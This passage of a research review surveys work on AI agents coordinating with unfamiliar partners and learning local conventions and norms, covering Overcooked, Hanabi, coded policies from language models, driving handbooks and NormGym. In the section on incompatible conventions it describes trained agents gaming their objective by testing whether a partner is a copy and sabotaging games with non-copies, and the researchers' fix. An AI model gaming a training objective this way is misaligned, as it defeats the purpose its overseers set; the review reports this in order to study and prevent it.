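These baselines are no longer the best results. Chirra and colleagues had language models write policies as code and improve them through test games, without information about future partners. In the simple Grounded Coordination kitchen, programs written in separate sessions averaged 129 to 137 points when playing together, depending on the model.

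### Partners that are incompatible on purpose

Training 32 agents from different random starts may produce 30 versions of the same convention. Rewarding the agents for acting differently doesn't solve this, because many differences are trivial. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives an example in which two pairs of cooks divide the work identically but walk different routes. The cooks can swap partners between pairs without losing any points, so an agent that can work with one pair can already work with the other.

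Sarkar and colleagues therefore look for conventions that score badly together. They train conventions one after another. Each new policy π maximises

*J*(π, π) − α *J*(π, π*),

where π* is whichever earlier convention works best with π. The first term demands a good convention and the second an incompatible one.

An agent can cheat this objective by testing whether its partner is a copy of itself. For example, it might put a plate in an odd place and watch whether its partner picks it up. A copy will pick it up, and the two will then cooperate. If the plate stays put, the agent ruins the game on purpose. The two conventions then score badly together even if they are otherwise the same. To prevent this, the team adds games that start with a random mixture of moves from both kinds of pairing and switch to ordinary self-play at an unannounced moment. An agent that responds to a strange start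 with sabotage now lowers its own reward.

The team tested the remedy in a game where two players try to land on the same spot on a five-place line, and stepping off the line brings a large penalty. Agents trained without the mixed games stepped off in 16 per cent of games when paired with an agent using the earlier convention. Agents trained with a moderate weight on the mixed games never did, and they still achieved a perfect score with themselves. With too much weight, the new agent followed the earlier convention exactly in 24 per cent of games, although it was meant to learn a different one.

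For Overcooked, Sarkar and colleagues generated eight conventions and trained one agent to imitate all of them while playing well with itself. The agent played with 25 people in a ring-shaped kitchen and averaged 3.68, compared with 2.08 for a self-play agent and 2.24 for one trained with partners that merely acted differently. An agent trained without mixed games averaged 2.48, and an expert human partner averaged 3.25.

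### Separating skill from convention

When an agent changes partners, it should not have to relearn the task. Shih and colleagues split its network into a task module, which it uses with everyone, and a small partner module for each individual. For partner *i*, the probability of an action *a* in situation *s* is proportional to

task module(*a*, *s*) × partner module *i*(*a*, *s*).

An extra term in training pushes the task module towards the average of the best replies to all the training partners. In a lever game, if only one lever wins, the task module learns to give it a probability of 1. If two levers win and half of the training partners use each, it gives both a probability of 0.5 and the losing levers zero. With a new partner, the agent keeps the task module and starts a new partner module, which only has to learn which of the two winning levers this partner prefers.

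The split also lets an agent carry a partner's conventions into a new task. To check whether people do this, Shih and colleagues had 23 pairs practise a lever game online and then play a new version. Pairs matched more often on their first try when the two winning levers stayed the same than when they changed.

With the extra training term, agents generally adapted to new partners faster than agents trained with rival methods in the lever game, a block-placing task and a one-colour version of Hanabi. The partners were mostly programs, though in one lever test the team built them from the study participants' choices. The method shortens learning on site, but agents still need some practice with each new partner. It also assumes that a partner's choice in one situation reveals nothing about their choices in others. That is wrong for many everyday conventions, since a person who keeps left in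 one corridor will probably keep left in the next.

### Following or leading

An agent trained by fictitious co-play always follows, because none of its training partners could change. If its partner starts with a poor convention but knows a better one, both of them stay with the poor one. Sriraman and colleagues designed ConventionPlay for partners of this kind. It builds the training in three steps:

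1. Train many agents by self-play, pair them all with one another, and group them into conventions by their scores. Each of these partners follows one convention and cannot change.
2. Draw random sets of conventions, each with at least two but never all of them. For each set, train an agent with partners that follow those conventions only. These agents can adapt, but within limits.
3. Train the final agent with both kinds of partner, without telling it which kind it has.

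To score well in the last step, the agent has to try a valuable convention and see whether its partner follows it. If the partner does, the pair keeps using it. If not, the agent tries another or adopts the one its partner is already using.

The team tested this in three games. In the first, two players try to choose the same action in each of 20 rounds. In the second, they have to meet at one of six landmarks. In the third, Task-Relay, they use tools to build an object, which they can do in five ways. The table shows the versions of the games in which every convention has a different value. Scores are normalised, and the best rival is the highest scorer among seven other versions of existing methods. The team built the adaptable partners by the same procedure as in the second step.

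| Game | Partner | Best rival | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | Fixed | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| Matching actions | Adaptable | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| Meeting at a landmark | Fixed | 56.5 | 60.6 |
| Meeting at a landmark | Adaptable | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Task-Relay | Fixed | 44.3 | 44.7 |
| Task-Relay | Adaptable | 14.5 | 53.7 |

The largest gain is in Task-Relay, where two agents that both prefer to follow can wait for each other indefinitely. An agent that moves first breaks the deadlock. Across all their tests with conventions of unequal value, Sriraman and colleagues report gains of 10 to 50 per cent with adaptable partners and losses of up to 5 per cent with fixed partners. The loss was sometimes larger compared with the best rival. In a version of Task-Relay where only some conventions differed in value, ConventionPlay scored 74.3 with fixed partners, while the best rival scored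 81.3.

Probing slows ConventionPlay down. When a fixed partner used the least valuable convention in the matching game, ConventionPlay took three to six rounds to adopt it, while most of its rivals took one to three. Losing a few rounds matters little in a game of 20, but two people passing in a corridor have only one chance to coordinate. The tests also involved few conventions and no people, and people may object to being steered.

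### Do generated partners resemble people?

Every method that trains with a generated population depends on that population containing something close to the hosts' conventions. Agents that learn from a reward leave out behaviors that earn less of it. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an Overcooked kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. Every partner produced by fictitious co-play makes onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may start a tomato soup, and the agent trained with those partners then spoils it by adding onions.

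Sarkar and colleagues checked which of their eight conventions people used. They took 5,000 situations from people's games with their agent and trained a classifier to assign each one to a convention. It assigned 2,349 of them with a probability above 50 per cent. It assigned half of those to the first convention, which plain self-play had found, a quarter to the third and 15 per cent to the eighth. Three of the eight had essentially none. The first convention was the most common for 20 of the 25 people.

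People therefore differed from one another, but much less than the generated partners did. The classifier could choose only among the eight conventions, so it could not have detected another convention that people used but that was absent from training. More than half of the situations did not clearly match any convention. The people were also responding to the agent and may have adapted to its behavior.

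Sriraman and colleagues correct for one bias by giving each discovered convention equal weight in training, however many agents follow it. In a matching game where training had produced a population unevenly spread across conventions, this raised the score by up to 40 per cent. But the correction assumes that partners are spread evenly across the conventions. The test partners were, whereas the people in the ring-shaped kitchen clustered on one. Equal weights are a reasonable starting point when a developer knows nothing about the hosts, though even a rough count of how many follow each convention would be better.

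Weighting cannot add a convention that training never produced. For example, level 5 off-belief agents hardly ever use the finesse, so even a large population of them would give a newcomer almost no practice with it.

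## Giving the agent a written description of local conventions

A person can learn the finesse by reading about it. The H-group conventions, published by the hanab.live community, explain it and other signals with worked examples. Other host populations have handbooks, or a member willing to write their conventions down. Language models can take such a text as input, so a developer who has no recordings of the hosts may still be able to tell the agent what they do.

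### Policies written as code

In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues tested coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. Each model received a description of a game's rules, its scoring and what each player sees, and had to write a program that would play well with programs from other sessions. For up to two hours, the model could have copies of its program play together, study the results and revise the code. It had no access to the internet or to programs from other sessions. The researchers worded the prompts differently in each session, so identical instructions could not explain why programs matched. The finished program then played without further help from the model.

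The first tests included no written conventions, so they measure how well a model can prepare to play with strangers using only the rules. The table gives the average scores when programs from separate sessions of the same model play together. In Yokai, players look at face-down cards and move them until each colour forms a connected group.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
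|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook, simple | 174 | 197 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 162 | 193 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 129 | 130 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 133 | 130 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | 155 | 168 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 202 | 120 | 177 | 218 |
| Yokai, 9 cards, perfect memory | 4.7 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Yokai, 9 cards, imperfect memory | 4.3 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
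| Yokai, 16 cards, perfect memory | 5.1 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

No earlier method had scored above 112 with strangers in any of these kitchens, or above 23 in the two Test-time ones. In Yokai, Other-Play had reached 4.8 in the first setting, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol, but earlier methods scored almost nothing in the other two settings. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 over only 25 games in the imperfect-memory setting. Programs by different models also worked well together, and those by Astra and Fable made the best mixed pair.

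The Test-time kitchens are hard because only one cook sees the recipe, and the two cooks have to work out a signal during play. One of Fable's programs signals the first recipe by placing a marker on the top counter, and the second by placing markers on the middle and bottom counters. If the pot stays empty for 20 steps, or the partner starts adding the wrong ingredient, the program tries another pattern for the second recipe. Another program, written for the cook who can't see the recipe, weighs 17 explanations of its partner's signals, including that they mean nothing, and updates the weights after each delivery.

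Some clashes remain. In the wide Test-time kitchen, Claude Opus 5's programs averaged 209 points when paired with copies of themselves but 120 when paired with one another. Weaker models did much worse. GPT-5.6 Luna's programs averaged 8 and 4 points with one another in the Test-time kitchens.

### Hanabi with the conventions written down

For Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues ran the models with and without a description of the H-group's Level 1 conventions, the basic level that the Will-Hanabi bot follows. The table gives the programs' scores when playing with that bot and with the human proxies. For comparison, the bot averages 21.05 with itself, and the human proxies average 23.80 with each other.

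| Model | Bot, no description | Bot, with description | Proxies, no description | Proxies, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.80 | 1.28 | 4.88 | 1.36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.13 | 10.05 | 13.68 | 8.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.42 | 18.54 | 15.53 | 16.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.38 | 18.21 | 18.60 | 17.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.09 | 19.98 | 17.02 | 17.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.87 | 20.25 | 19.34 | 18.17 |

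The description cut Fable's mismatch loss with the bot from 29 to 4 per cent. The conventionally trained agents tested earlier all lost at least 74 per cent. In three-player games, Astra's programs never completed a finesse without the description, but with it they completed 32 per cent of those available to them, compared with 48 per cent for the bot.

With the human proxies, the description made no clear difference to the four strongest models. Two scored higher and two lower, and Fable's drop of 1.17 points is small relative to its margins of error. The bot follows the rules in the description, but the proxies learned from people, who may use more advanced conventions or apply the basic ones loosely. A description is likely to help less when it matches the hosts' conventions less closely.

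A written description can also do harm if the model can't turn it into a working program. Luna's average with copies of its own program fell from 13.82 to 1.54 when it received the conventions, and GPT-5.5's fell from 16.76 to 11.40. These programs would have failed with any partner.

### Using the program to guide self-play

Even the best of these programs score several points less with themselves than a trained neural network does. Chirra and colleagues suggest that it is hard to write code that draws the right conclusions from a long history of play. A network can learn to do this over billions of steps, but self-play gives it no way to use a text. Their hybrid method trains a network to minimise

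self-play loss + λ × average of −log π(*a* | history),

where *a* is the action the written program would take and π is the probability the network gives that action. They set λ to 0.2. If the network gives the program's action a probability of 0.9, the second term adds about 0.02 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1, it adds about 0.46. The network can therefore depart from the program where that brings enough extra reward, but it has a reason to keep the program's conventions where several would work equally well. Like the clone penalty in the driving study, the term applies in every situation the network reaches.

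The hybrid guided by Astra's programs averaged 24.28 points with itself and 24.14 across training runs. It scored 21.97 with the Will-Hanabi bot, more than the bot scores with itself, and 21.75 with the human proxies, a mismatch loss of 9 per cent. The hybrid guided by Fable's programs scored 21.69 with the bot and 20.98 with the proxies. In five-player games, though, the Astra hybrid scored 20.03 with the bot, slightly less than the programs that guided it, which scored 20.91.

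### Did the models already know the games?

Language models may have read about these games in training, whereas the older methods start with no knowledge of them. To check this, Chirra and colleagues asked four models to name and draw the six kitchens and explain the coordination problem in each. Astra could not name any of the kitchens or describe their problems, yet its programs outscored all the earlier methods in those kitchens. Two Claude models named all six, but no model drew any of them exactly.

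The team also designed two new kitchens. Programs from separate sessions averaged 45 to 69 points in one and 59 to 77 in the other, depending on the model. Agents trained by self-play averaged 31 and 36 with partners from other runs. The models therefore probably didn't rely on memorised solutions, although their programs may contain useful ideas from training material that the models can't reproduce when prompted.

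Prior knowledge is a more serious concern in Hanabi. The models earned 83 to 89 per cent of the marks on questions about the H-group conventions, so even the programs they wrote without the description may reflect some knowledge of them. That could be one reason why the program Fable wrote before receiving the description scored 14.87 with the bot. The starting score might be lower with a group whose conventions are not on the internet. The same models were worse at applying the conventions, solving only 42 to 75 per cent of worked examples.

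When the researchers told the models only to maximise the self-play score, the stronger models scored higher with copies of their own programs but had a larger gap between that score and their score with strangers. When told to prepare for strangers, the stronger models did better with them. A developer therefore has to tell the model to prepare for strangers, because a capable model can also become very good at private conventions.

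None of these tests involved people. Chirra and colleagues warn against reading the results as evidence that the agents can coordinate safely or effectively with humans in real-world settings.

### Why earlier language models failed

Evidence from only months earlier pointed the other way. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested older models in small games, including the one with the hidden pet. Some models chose each move themselves, while others wrote a program in a single attempt. The programs averaged 9.75 points when paired with copies of themselves, because they used the light as a code. When paired with another model's program, they averaged −0.51, although removing the barrier guarantees 5 points.

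The models often identified the choice of code as arbitrary but still concluded that one version was natural. Gemini 3 Pro took "light on" to mean a cat, and GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. Several models relied on alphabetical order, which can change with the language of the instructions. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Hund* comes before *Katze* in German.

Hayler and colleagues then added a short text telling the models to avoid any signal that could be swapped for an equivalent one. The average score when one model's program played with another's rose to 4.46, and models that chose their own moves removed the barrier every time. In a small test with five games per pairing, the text worked in all 16 pairings of four models, whereas examples of good coordination from other games left four pairings below 5 points.

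The text doesn't describe any local convention, and it made the models too cautious when they had time to develop one. Without the text, pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.80 points in a ten-round game by agreeing on a code as they played. With it, they took the safe option every round and scored 50.

Newer models and the chance to revise a program both help explain the better results in November. When Chirra and colleagues limited Astra to a single attempt, it still beat the strongest trained agents in nine of ten tasks. Revising the first submitted program raised the average score between separate sessions in all 30 combinations of model and task they compared. But newer models can still make the old mistake. Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier in only 6 to 11 per cent of trials. Claude Opus 5 never removed it at its lowest reasoning setting but did in 74 per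 cent of trials at its highest.

### Traffic rules from a handbook

Most places already have a written description of how to drive there, the local driver's handbook. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents LLaDA, a system that uses this handbook. Suppose a driver from California plans to turn right at a red light in New York City and another driver honks. A language model picks one or two keywords from the plan and the event, and the system finds the handbook paragraphs that contain them. The model then revises the plan, because drivers in New York City may not turn right on red unless a sign allows it.

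In a survey, 24 people judged LLaDA's advice for eight situations while able to consult the relevant law. They said the advice strictly followed the law in 70 per cent of cases and was very or extremely helpful in 83 per cent.

The effect on automated driving was much smaller. Li and colleagues trained a driving model on data from Singapore, where cars keep left, and tested it on data from Boston, where they keep right. Over three seconds, LLaDA reduced the model's average distance from the human driver's path from 0.63 to 0.62 metres and its collision rate from 0.58 to 0.56 per cent. Local rules may seldom matter within three seconds, so the test could understate how much the rules help when they do matter. LLaDA was also too slow to control a car in real time and depended on accurate descriptions of the scene.

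Finding the rule that applies to a situation is also difficult. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and had a language model identify the road situations each one covers. With a plain prompt, the model found 96 per cent of the correct situations, but only 19 per cent of those it listed were correct. For example, it often assumed that a rule mentioning traffic lights applied at junctions, even if the rule didn't say so. A car that relied on this prompt would often apply irrelevant rules. The team's method, which learns a short prompt for each type of situation, still found 95 per cent of the correct situations, and 76 per cent of those it listed were correct.

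Other researchers translate traffic law into formulas that software can check. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes a system that does this for German rules, including their time limits. Even a perfect translation would cover only what the law requires. A delivery robot that expected London's turning drivers to follow the Highway Code could roll in front of a car. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) points out that strictly law-abiding cars can disrupt traffic or invite aggressive drivers to exploit them, while cars that adapt to local habits may break the law. A developer who gives a car both the handbook and an account of local practice also has to specify which takes priority when they conflict.

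### Naming a culture in the prompt

The shortest description names only the hosts' country. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight language models with the cultural profiles of six countries, with and without the country's name in the prompt. Naming the country reduced the total distance from the profiles for seven of the eight models. The distance summed over all eight models fell by 13 per cent for the United States, which they already resembled most, but rose by 3.5 per cent for Iran. The results for France were worse than expected.

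Better wording can bring a model's answers closer to a population's survey responses. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren and Cook (2026) used software to search for such prompts, and the results often worked better than prompts written by hand. The search requires survey data from the host population, so it doesn't suit a developer who knows only where that population lives.

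Writing the prompt in the local language is not a reliable shortcut either. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) tested whether four models could recognise culture-specific stereotypes. All four did better on American stereotypes when prompted in Dutch than in English, partly because they were less likely to mistake harmless statements for stereotypes.

A prompt that names a culture can encourage stereotyping. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) describes a loss of individual distinctiveness, in which the model adapts to a culture by portraying its members as more alike. This matters for conventions such as personal distance, on which people in the same country differ. These studies also measured values and judgements rather than conduct, so a model whose survey answers match a country's average may still refuse an invitation in a way that people there find rude.

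### Conventions that are hard to write down

Hanabi is a favourable case because its players have already noticed their conventions, agreed on them and written them up for newcomers. Nobody can do that for a convention the group follows without noticing. An agent that looks up conventions also has to know when to look. LLaDA advises a human driver only when asked, and a driver who doesn't realise that a local rule differs has no reason to ask.

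Timing is also hard to describe. Telling a voice agent to pause briefly before answering is too imprecise, because the differences between languages are fractions of a second. Describing what to measure may work better. One of Astra's Overcooked programs estimates how quickly its partner adds ingredients and uses that to decide when to press a button that shows the recipe but deducts points. A voice agent could similarly adjust its pauses to the speaker, as long as it can do so within one conversation.

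When members of a group disagree, as visitors to the Tokyo museum do, a single rule will be wrong for some of them. If the writer asks only one person, the description may present that person's habit as everyone's. A more useful description would list the competing habits and the signs that distinguish them. The agent would still have to infer each person's habit from their behaviour, which is a different ability from following a written rule.

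## Letting the agent learn on site from behaviour and disapproval

An agent can infer a habit by revising a probability each time it sees someone act. Suppose a robot enters a building 95 per cent sure that people there keep left, which leaves 5 per cent for keeping right. It assumes that nine passes in ten follow the custom, whichever it is. A pass on the right is then nine times likelier if the custom is to keep right. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, each such pass multiplies the odds on keep-right by nine:

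5 : 95, then 45 : 95, then 405 : 95, then 3,645 : 95.

The robot's belief in keep-right therefore rises from 5 per cent to 32 per cent after one pass, 81 per cent after two and 97 per cent after three. It can watch all three from the side of the corridor without getting in anyone's way. Training in the source population can slow this learning by making the agent too sure of the convention there. A robot that arrived 99.9 per cent sure of keep-left would be only 42 per cent sure of keep-right after the same three passes.

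Agents trained in advance to recognise different partners make a similar inference, but only among conventions they have practised. On site, an agent may meet rules it wasn't trained for. To cope with them, it needs what researchers call normative competence, which is the ability to work out which expectations a group enforces from what its members do and penalise, and to act on those expectations.

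### Why norms are harder to infer than a passing side

The corridor has two candidate rules, but most places have far more. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) simulates a small society whose members gather apples, clean a river and have their own territories, with 68 rules that might be in force. Any combination of these rules is possible, so a complete calculation would have to compare 2⁶⁸ sets, or about 300 billion billion. The learning agent instead updates the probability of each rule separately.

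The learner also had to tell a prohibition from a lack of interest, which is the difficulty with the unwritten rule against staring. It assumed that everyone wants apples, so if agents kept walking past apples in someone else's territory, a prohibition was the more likely explanation. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) found that a model of this kind closely predicts how people infer norms, but only if it includes both desires and norms. Many participants were certain that a norm existed before they had seen anyone act, like the robot that arrives sure that people keep left.

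Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps, with no sanctions. It picked up 83 per cent of the five rules they followed, but only 32 per cent of the rules it adopted were among those five. For instance, it concluded that nobody may move when more than 55 per cent of the river is dirty, because the others cleaned the river regularly and it never saw anyone move in those conditions. It was also unsure about the real duty of farmers to pay their cleaners in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them, and when they failed, the learner often took this as evidence against the duty.

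*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) points out that when nearly everyone complies, an agent learning from sanctions has few violations to learn from. A newcomer may therefore never see people enforce the rules they follow most consistently. The paper proposes learning from compliant behaviour instead.

A lack of objections is also evidence that a behaviour is allowed. Suppose an agent thinks a library is equally likely to forbid or allow eating, and that if eating is forbidden, someone objects to 30 per cent of breaches. Each meal that passes without an objection multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 0.7, so after ten such meals its probability is about 3 per cent. An agent that learned only from objections would still put it at 50 per cent.

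But silence can also be a sanction, as when people stop replying to someone who has offended them. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that informal rules about how to punish a breach differ substantially between societies. An agent new to a society may therefore have to learn how people there show disapproval before it can learn from their reactions.

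### Agents that learn from each other's punishments

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues built agents that learn from both punishment and its absence. Each agent trains a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group will punish a given act. Whenever one agent could punish another, a punishment is labelled as disapproval and anything else as approval. The team compares this to driving, where each moment when a nearby driver could honk but doesn't is a sign of approval. The agents also earn a small reward for punishing acts that their classifier predicts the group will punish.

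In one of the test games, berries come in three colours, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it fills. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green. Groups with the classifier were more likely to settle on a single colour, and earned more. Sometimes they settled on blue, which no agent preferred. So even a newcomer that reads a group's sanctions perfectly learns only what the group enforces, which may not be what its members want.

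In the other game, agents did best when they could observe every punishment in the group. Those that learned only from punishments they witnessed did less well, though still better than agents with no classifier. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars could share a database of sanctions to adapt to each city's driving habits. They also had to stop training the classifier partway through, because otherwise the group's earnings rose and then fell. One possible reason is that once punishment has eliminated an act, the classifier gets no more examples of it and stops classifying it as forbidden. All the agents in these experiments learned at the same time, so the results are better evidence about how a group forms a norm than about how a newcomer joins one.

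### Rules with no purpose

Many norms do not serve to prevent harm, so a newcomer cannot guess them all by asking what would harm the group. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call these norms "silly rules", to distinguish them from important rules, which directly affect people's welfare. In their simulations, groups with many silly rules were less likely to collapse when members underestimated how many others were willing to punish violations, provided the rules took little effort to follow and enforce.

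In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) study agents that forage where one kind of berry is poisonous. The poison takes effect late, so it is hard to connect the illness with the berry. Agents learn to avoid the berry better when others punish them for eating it, because the punishment comes sooner. Adding a second taboo, against a harmless berry, raised the group's overall returns further by helping the agents learn to enforce and obey rules in general.

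An agent placed in a new group therefore has little reason to think that people don't enforce a rule just because it seems pointless. Silly rules are also useful in tests, because a researcher can invent an arbitrary rule that, unlike queuing, the model can't have learned from its training data.

### NormGym: fifty invented norms

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, used such rules to test whether language models can learn norms on site. A newcomer enters a grid-like café with five to nine other agents and has to reach two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving. A hidden norm applies to everyone. There are 50 norms in four families:

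- access, such as a ban on leaving by the bottom door;
- procedure, such as moving only on even-numbered turns;
- coordination, mostly queues with prescribed shapes, such as a zigzag to the left;
- allocation, such as a separate exit for each shirt colour.

Agents can physically break the norm, but a red X immediately appears on any that do, visible to everyone. The newcomer also loses 20 points for each breach and gains 10 for each goal. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so there are violations to observe. At every step, the model outputs its current guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess.

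After 200 steps, the researchers hold the model's last stated belief fixed and test it in three new episodes in the café and three in another setting, such as a library or a bank. They arrange each episode so that the shortest route breaks the norm. Joint success means reaching both goals without ever breaking the norm. The percentages in the table are for the café, except in the last column, which covers the other settings.

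| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best human result per norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

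Four smaller models with downloadable weights scored between 0 and 4 per cent. The strongest models struggled mainly to find out the norm, rather than to reach the goals or obey a known rule. Opus 5 scored 95.7 per cent in the café on the goals alone, and telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm more than doubled its joint success. The models' small losses in other settings suggest that a norm, once learned, carries over fairly well.

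The human figure is based on the best result for each norm, so it shows that people can solve the task, but not that they usually do. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, which makes about four attempts per norm. If each attempt had an independent 41 per cent chance of success, at least one of the four would succeed 88 per cent of the time. The average person could therefore have done worse than Opus 5.

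### What the models learned from, and what they ignored

The accuracy of the models' stated beliefs rose mainly in the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept breaking norms. A model's beliefs improved most after its own violations, less after violations by others, and hardly at all after compliant behaviour. By contrast, most human participants said they had relied on watching others or on both kinds of evidence equally.

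In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another shirt-colour group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves, and none drew a penalty. Every breach in NormGym draws a penalty, so a single unpunished move ruled the belief out. Even if the group had punished only one breach in 20, the chance of all 173 going unpunished would have been about 1 in 7,000. The model kept the belief until it received a penalty itself.

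The test setup may exaggerate this pattern. The text given to the model reports the newcomer's own sanctions, but the red X on another agent appears only in the image. The model's memory holds the last ten steps, plus up to five earlier steps on which it was at fault. Even so, about 30 of the 173 moves would have been in its memory at any one time.

Models can learn from observed behaviour in simpler conditions than NormGym's. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) put agents into two arbitrarily named groups and had them hand out points. When the agents saw a history in which their group treated everyone equally, favouritism fell to about zero in all fifteen models, and when the history favoured the other group, the agents did too. These agents could copy the behaviour they saw, whereas in NormGym the model has to infer the rule from what nobody does or what people do without a penalty.

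Li and colleagues also tried to train the skill. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on 17 others from the same families. The best training taught the model both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether another agent's move would break the norm. Its accuracy at judging moves rose from 53 to 84 per cent (guessing would give 50). But its joint success in the full test rose only from 0 to 13.7 per cent (7 of 51 episodes), and it still hardly revised its beliefs after watching others. Larger models might gain more from the same training.

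NormGym is easier than a real workplace because the norm never changes, every breach draws an immediate public sanction, and the other agents follow scripts. Real people object late, inconsistently or not at all. A workplace is easier in other ways, because people can explain what the newcomer did wrong and most of their rules are less strange than moving on even-numbered turns. The team also did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which turned written Hanabi conventions into better programs than older models did, so newer models may score higher on NormGym too.

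### Mistaking habits for rules

An agent that copies everything its hosts do will follow their personal quirks as well as their norms. At the end of NormGym's learning phase, 43 per cent of the separate rules in Opus 5's stated beliefs were spurious. In one run it learned the correct queue but also invented an exit route and several forbidden areas, much as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner had added a rule about the river.

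Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested this. A newcomer, run by a small language model, discusses difficult exam questions with two established agents. The established agents share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". Otherwise they answer "No response", which doesn't reveal what was wrong. A memory of the last ten discussions was not enough for the newcomer to learn such norms, even with a frontier model. It did better with a second model that compared its draft with the established agents' messages and edited the draft to match.

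The researchers then gave the established agents personal habits that nobody enforced. Models that followed the norm better also copied more of these habits, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. Attending to which messages had drawn a sanction reduced the copying but did not stop it.

Next, the team limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the established agents habits such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying them left fewer words for the task. Both accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly all the models, by more than half for the best one, whereas a selective learner would have dropped the sonnets. Children also copy unnecessary actions, often because they take them for norms, but Wynn and colleagues cite experiments in which children copied less when copying had a downside for them.

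A smaller test in NormGym had better results. It used eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved perfectly and gave all the other agents an additional, unenforced habit. The model still scored 100 per cent on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. Because the model had already succeeded on these norms, the test provides little evidence about cases where the model is unsure of the rule.

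### Learning over repeated conversations

Breaches of etiquette are harder to penalise with a red X. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026) studied etiquette in simulated conversations, using 1,264 scenarios built from documented norms in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. In each, a learner wants something from a partner from that culture, who may grant it only if the learner follows an unstated norm. After at most four turns, a judge gives the learner a reputation score of 1 for following the norm, 0 for partly following it or −1 for breaking it.

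The learners were six small models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters each. The researchers compared three aids. The first is turn-by-turn reasoning, in which the model reasons about the situation and the likely norms before each reply. The second stores guesses about the partner's beliefs and desires and can update them at every turn. The third is reflective memory. After each conversation, the model uses the transcript and score to write down general norms, which it retrieves later in similar situations. Each learner went through 50 scenarios per culture three times. The table gives average scores for the larger model in each family, with the two memory methods measured on the second and third rounds.

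| Model | No aid | Turn-by-turn reasoning | Memory updated each turn | Reflective memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.17 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Llama3-8B | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.03 |

Reflective memory gave the highest average for all six models. Most of the improvement came by the second round, and a third round did not reliably bring more. The researchers think that updating the memory at every turn amplifies chance details of a conversation. A whole conversation with a score at the end gives the model more to generalise from, although human hosts rarely give scores.

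Some of the gain comes from meeting the same scenario again, since the first memory retrieved was always from that scenario. In new scenarios from the same cultures, the stored norms raised Gemma4-E4B's score by 0.12, compared with 0.21 in repeated scenarios, and Qwen3-8B's by 0.06, compared with 0.18. So the models learned something that transfers to new scenarios, but less than the table suggests.

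The models might also have been recalling etiquette from their training data. To check, Liu and colleagues wrote 15 scenarios with inverted norms, such as paying respect to children instead of seniors, and hid the partner's culture. Memory raised Gemma4-E4B's score from −0.422 to −0.033, a large improvement, but a score just below zero still means slightly more breaches than successes. The score showed no statistically significant trend across rounds, so the experiment is weak evidence that the model would keep improving in an unfamiliar culture.

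### One model as partner and judge

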